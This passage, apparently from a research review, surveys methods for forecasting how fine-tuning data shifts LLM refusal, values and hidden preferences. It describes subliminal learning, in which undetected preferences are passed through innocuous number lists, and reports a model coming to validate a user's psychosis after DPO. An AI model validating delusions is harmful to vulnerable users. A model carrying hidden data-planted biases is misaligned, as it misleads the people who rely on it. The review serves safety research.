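Bhalla and colleagues ran this kind of test for refusal. They added and subtracted the SFT model's refusal direction in the trained models and measured how often each model refused. They repeated the test with a direction recomputed for each trained model. The two directions had similar effects in most cases, including after ordinary DPO. DPO appears to have made harmful answers more common without replacing the refusal mechanism, perhaps by changing which requests trigger it.

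The exception was a training method meant to strengthen refusals by shifting the model's activations along the refusal direction while it trained on the chosen responses. In Llama this worked almost as well as reward shaping, with a safety score of 0.914 compared with 0.917. But across the four models, it left the refusal direction less able to push the model towards compliance, even when the researchers recomputed the direction, while reward shaping largely preserved that effect. So two versions of Llama can refuse harmful requests about equally well and still differ in how refusal works inside them.

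## Predicting changes in values, hidden biases and transfer from a dataset

OLMo's preference data changes many things besides refusal. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) tries to predict how a dataset will shift a model's ranking of 265 values, such as "playfulness & humor" and "mental health sensitivity". Like the SAE forecasts for DPO, its method needs only the dataset and the untuned model, but it reduces the whole dataset to a single average.

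### Ranking 265 values

The researchers used an existing test of 43,960 user queries, each of which sets two values against each other. With sample answers as a guide, an LLM judge rates how far the model's answer favours each value, from 0 to 6. The value with the higher rating wins, and a Bradley-Terry model turns the wins into scores s, much as chess ratings do:

P(value i beats value j) = 1 / (1 + exp(sⱼ − sᵢ)).

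Adding the same constant to every score does not change these probabilities, so the scores give only the order of the values and the gaps between them. A model that started expressing all its values more strongly could keep the same scores.

Tests of OLMo 3 7B after each stage of training showed that its values changed most during instruction SFT and DPO, and least during the final stage of reinforcement learning. SFT moved safety-related values such as "trauma responsiveness" up the ranking, and DPO moved them down again.

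To forecast such changes, the researchers represent each training example z by a vector u(z) and each value by a vector v, which they get from the test's sample answers. The predicted change in a value is the average of u(z) · v over the dataset. They tried three versions of u(z):

- **Gradients:** the negative gradient of the training loss with respect to the model's activations.
- **Activations:** for DPO, the chosen response's activations minus the rejected one's; for SFT, the projection difference's comparison with the model's own response.
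- **Text embeddings:** differences between vectors that a separate model computes from the text alone.

They interpret averages only relative to each other, because v may contain a generic component that almost any dataset would match. If a dataset's average is 0.9 for playfulness and 0.7 for caution, they predict only that playfulness will increase relative to caution.

Most of the rank correlations between predicted and actual changes were positive. Activations gave better predictions for DPO, while text embeddings gave better predictions for SFT. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels) reports a correlation of 0.741 for OLMo's DPO stage using activations. The predictions failed for both of OLMo's SFT stages, perhaps because SFT can change a model so much that its original responses are no longer a useful comparison.

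Training OLMo on buggy code lowered some safety-related values. Text embeddings did not predict this, because the examples look like ordinary programming, but the model's activations predicted the changes moderately well. This is only one dataset, but it shows why a forecast may need the model's representations as well as the text.

Forecasts from 1% of a dataset were similar to those from all of it. The researchers infer that the values are spread throughout the data, but a random sample would give a stable average even if the values were concentrated in a small share of it. A 1% sample of 260,000 preference pairs has 2,600 pairs, so if only one pair in twenty reflected the values, the sample would still include about 130 such pairs.

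### Many values, few independent changes

For some values, such as "intellectual property rights", the sample answers that most favour the value are consistently refusals, so these values all fall together when a model starts refusing less. A forecaster who guessed only that refusals would become rarer could therefore get much of the ranking right, and the correlation of 0.741 across 265 values may not reflect many separate correct predictions. Sun and colleagues conclude that most of the change during DPO came from fewer refusals, and that their method was probably detecting this.

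To reduce the problem, the researchers built a second test from queries unlikely to provoke refusals, and none of the sample answers were refusals. Value changes on this test still correlated with refusal, though less strongly, so a broader safety factor seems to be involved. The value vectors also have a lot in common. Of their two main components, one roughly separates safe from unsafe values and the other emotion from logic. Forecasts from the top components alone were sometimes slightly better than those from the full vectors.

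For one preference dataset, HH-Harmless, the forecast got the direction of the safety change wrong. The chosen responses in that dataset are safer than the rejected ones, so the forecast was that OLMo would become safer. It became less safe, because even the chosen responses were much less safe than what OLMo would have written. The simple formula for preference data assumes that the untuned model wrote both responses, and the predicted change had the wrong sign because that assumption was false here.

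The researchers also ran a small version of the label-swapping test on a subset of OLMo's preference data. Values associated with refusal rose, as a reversed forecast implies. But the changes were larger and followed refusal more closely than those from the original labels, even though swapping leaves the size of every difference the same. Making the SFT model safer was apparently easier than undoing the safety it had already learned, an asymmetry that an average over the dataset can't capture.

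### Every behaviour has a most influential example

The researchers also argue that attribution can't replace forecasting. Any behaviour has a most influential example, whatever the dataset teaches overall. After OLMo had learned to validate a user's psychosis during DPO, the researchers scored the preference pairs with Goodfire's activation method. The top pair rewarded compliance over refusal, which seems to explain the change, but the bottom pair rewarded the reverse, and the ranking doesn't explain why pairs like it failed to prevent the behaviour.

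Suppose that in one dataset 60 examples each push a behaviour up by one unit and 40 each push it down by one unit, while in another the numbers are reversed. The highest and lowest scores are the same in both, but the first dataset raises the behaviour by 20 units and the second lowers it by 20.

This is an objection to looking only at the top of a ranking. Adding up all the scores would give the net effect. The researchers point out that any attribution method suggests a forecasting method of this kind. The scores would have to be computed from the untuned model, as with influence functions.

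### Training on one value at a time

Ranking values within one dataset doesn't help a developer choose between datasets. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on one value at a time and measured the effect on other values. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and made separate DPO and SFT datasets for 49 of them. They trained four base models with each method, which gave eight 49 × 66 tables of effects.

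Each effect measures the change in how often a model acts on a value, from a before training to a′ afterwards. If the rate rises, the effect is the increase divided by the largest possible increase, (a′ − a)/(1 − a). If it falls, the effect is the change divided by the original rate, (a′ − a)/a. A rise from 0.6 to 0.7 gives an effect of 0.25, and a fall from 0.6 to 0.45 gives −0.25.

They predicted each effect from the similarity between the two values' vectors. When the vectors were embeddings of written descriptions of the values, similarity had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the effects. The best methods based on activations reached 0.45, or about a fifth of the variation in ranks. Embedding examples of behaviour instead of descriptions improved the predictions considerably, but less than using activations did.

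No similarity score could have done better than about 0.89, because a similarity score is the same in both directions and the effects of training are asymmetric. For example, training on honesty may affect kindness differently from how training on kindness affects honesty.

This is a much broader test than one dataset can provide, but the correlation pools all pairs of values, so some of it may come from values that shift easily regardless of the training data. The vectors also come from generic examples of each value, not from the training sets, so two datasets that teach the same value in different ways would get the same forecast.

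The relations between values were similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.84 between the models' similarity tables. Influence rankings of individual pieces of bad advice transferred less well across models. Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen-3-8B on 64 random sets of six values. Models trained on sets with more similar activation vectors kept to their values better after the experimenters inserted a contrary response into the conversation (correlation 0.43).

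### Hidden preferences in harmless-looking data

In "subliminal learning", a model picks up a preference from training data that never mentions it. For example, researchers instruct a model to love pandas, have it continue lists of numbers, and train another model on the lists. The second model names pandas more often when asked for its favourite animal. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use the name "Data2Behavior" for the task of predicting such effects before training.

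Their method runs every training example through the untuned model and averages the activations at the last token. If h is that average at some layer, they then ask the untuned model a test question and replace the layer's activation a with

a + αh,

where α sets the strength. They do this at all layers and count how often the answer shows the bias. The idea is plausible because narrow fine-tuning does shift activations in a roughly constant direction, even on unrelated text.

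The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B. The first four rows show how often the model names the hidden favourite, and the other rows show how often it gives an unsafe answer to an adversarial prompt.

| Training data | Before tuning | Forecast | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden preference for pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Hidden preference for the UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Hidden preference for Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
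| Hidden preference for New York | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |
| Harmless instructions, safety topics | 40.75% | 47.25% | 41.85% |
| Harmless instructions, other topics | 40.75% | 52.10% | 44.85% |
| Secure code | 40.75% | 45.05% | 47.85% |
| Insecure code | 40.75% | 44.85% | 45.40% |

Keyword searches and GPT-4o found none of the hidden preferences, so predicting three of the four directions correctly is a real achievement. The predicted sizes are less reliable, since they were close for pandas and the UK but far too low for Reagan.

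The forecast for New York was wrong in direction as well as size. Training on comparable data without the hidden preference lowered the rate even further, to 0.8%. The hidden signal may therefore have raised the rate slightly while fine-tuning in general lowered it. A forecast based only on the signal misses this general effect.

The choice of α is another problem. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and kept the result that, by their description, brought out the trait most while the text stayed coherent. With α = 0 the model is unchanged, so if they always pick the highest rate, they can never forecast a decrease. They also treated changes below a threshold as no change, and the threshold varied with the model and the task.

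The forecasts for unsafe answers all go in the right direction, but they rank both instruction datasets above both code datasets, and the actual order was the reverse. Subtracting the average can also have the same effect as adding it. For the instructions on safety topics, α = 2 gave 47.25% unsafe answers and α = −2 gave 48.0%. That rise probably comes more from disturbing the model's safety behaviour than from anything specific to the data.

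The method took about 450 seconds on the panda data, compared with 2,519 for fine-tuning. For a run that short, a developer could simply train the model and check the result. The time saved would matter more for larger runs or for screening many datasets.

A developer also has to know which questions to ask. The panda forecast comes from questions about favourite animals, so a developer who asked only about politics would miss it. Reading out the words associated with an activation shift can reveal a topic the developer didn't suspect, but the published version of that method needs the model after fine-tuning.

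### Features that examples in a prompt can shift

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, predict which subjects a model will get worse or better at after SFT on something else. Their SAE-based Transferability Score starts by estimating which SAE features fine-tuning will change. Instead of training the model, they put two solved examples from the training set into its prompt and measure how much each feature j changes on further questions x:

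changeⱼ = average of [hⱼ(x) − hⱼ(examples, x)]².

Here h is the feature's activation. They keep the 100 features that change most.

On LIMO, a set of 817 mathematics problems with worked solutions, 57 of these features were also among the 100 that SFT changed most in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Two random lists would share fewer than one feature on average. A better baseline would be the features most active on mathematical text, since SFT on mathematics might change those anyway.

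The features seem to matter for the task. When the researchers trained a small add-on that acted only through 3,000 predicted features in each of five layers, accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 74.7% to 76.9%, about a third of the gain from ordinary SFT. The same add-on with random features lowered accuracy to 74.0%.

The second step measures how much solved examples from another subject change the 100 features. The researchers add the examples to the prompt and sum the squared changes. A high total predicts a large change in accuracy on that subject.

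After training on LIMO, these scores had correlations of 0.77 to 0.81 with the size of the accuracy changes in three models. In Qwen the correlation was about 0.79, compared with 0.11 for the similarity between each subject and the training data. Even the change in the model's representations, which can be measured only after tuning, had a correlation of just 0.61. But the researchers tested only the subjects with the largest and smallest changes, which probably inflates the correlations.

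The score also doesn't predict whether accuracy will rise or fall. In these experiments accuracy fell in nearly every subject, so a forecaster who always predicted a decline would usually have been right. Engineering had the largest drop in all three models, 9 to 12 percentage points, so a forecaster could also have used one model's results to predict which subject would drop most in another.

The method did poorly for reinforcement learning. Its predicted features overlapped much less with the ones that changed, and the scores correlated weakly with accuracy changes. When Zhang and colleagues used the features that actually changed, the correlation became strong. This suggests that solved examples in a prompt are a poor substitute for reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts.

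### Projecting training gradients onto features

Gradients offer another way to estimate which features reinforcement learning will affect. Jing, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Teach the Way It Thinks*, use them to choose mathematics problems for training. A small model attempts each problem eight times, and a program checks the answers. For every token of an attempt, the researchers compute the gradient γ of the training loss with respect to the activation and project it onto each feature's direction d in the SAE:

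γ · d.

This is the simplified influence on a concept direction, with the sign flipped and a feature in place of the trait. A negative value means that increasing the feature would lower the loss.

They average the projections over tokens and attempts, keep 256 features, and drop the signs. They then go through the problems, strongest gradients first, and discard any problem whose pattern closely matches one they have already kept. They also keep the problems that the small model always fails, which have no gradient because every attempt earns the same reward.

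Training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the selected problems gave an average accuracy of 52.4% over six benchmarks, compared with 49.5% when training on all the problems. Selecting with raw activation gradients instead of SAE projections gave 50.8%. The SAE feature directions therefore seem to make the gradients more useful for choosing data.

Dropping the signs is a serious loss for predicting a mechanism. If one problem has projections of (3, 0) on two features and another has (−3, 0), training on them would push the first feature in opposite directions. Without the signs, the two problems look identical, and the method would discard one as redundant. The signed averages could predict which features will strengthen, but Jing and colleagues test only accuracy and don't compare the projections with the changes in features after training.

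### Direction, ranking and size

| Method | What it predicts | Direction | Ranking | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average projection onto values | Changes in 265 values | Only relative to other values | Up to 0.741 for OLMo's DPO | No |
| Similarity between values | How training on one value affects another | Not tested separately | 0.45 across pairs | No |
| Injecting the data's average | How often a suspected bias appears | Right for 3 of 4 hidden preferences | Poor across four safety datasets | Sometimes close, sometimes far off |
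| Transferability score | Accuracy changes by subject | No | 0.77–0.81, on selected subjects | Relative only |
| Gradient projection onto features | Which features a problem would affect | Signs dropped | Not tested | Relative only |

A developer deciding whether to use a dataset needs to know the direction and at least the rough size of the changes it would cause. Only the injection method tries to predict both, and the sizes it predicts depend heavily on α. Rankings are more useful for deciding what to test after training. A developer could use the predicted order of the 265 values to test the most likely changes first.

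There is even less evidence about internal mechanisms. Most of these studies use internal activations to make predictions but check them against answers or test scores. Only the transferability study also compares the predicted features with the ones that changed, but it measures their activity, not their causal effect.

Averaging over a whole dataset also hides lessons that depend on context, which is why Goodfire's researchers grouped OLMo's preference pairs before averaging.
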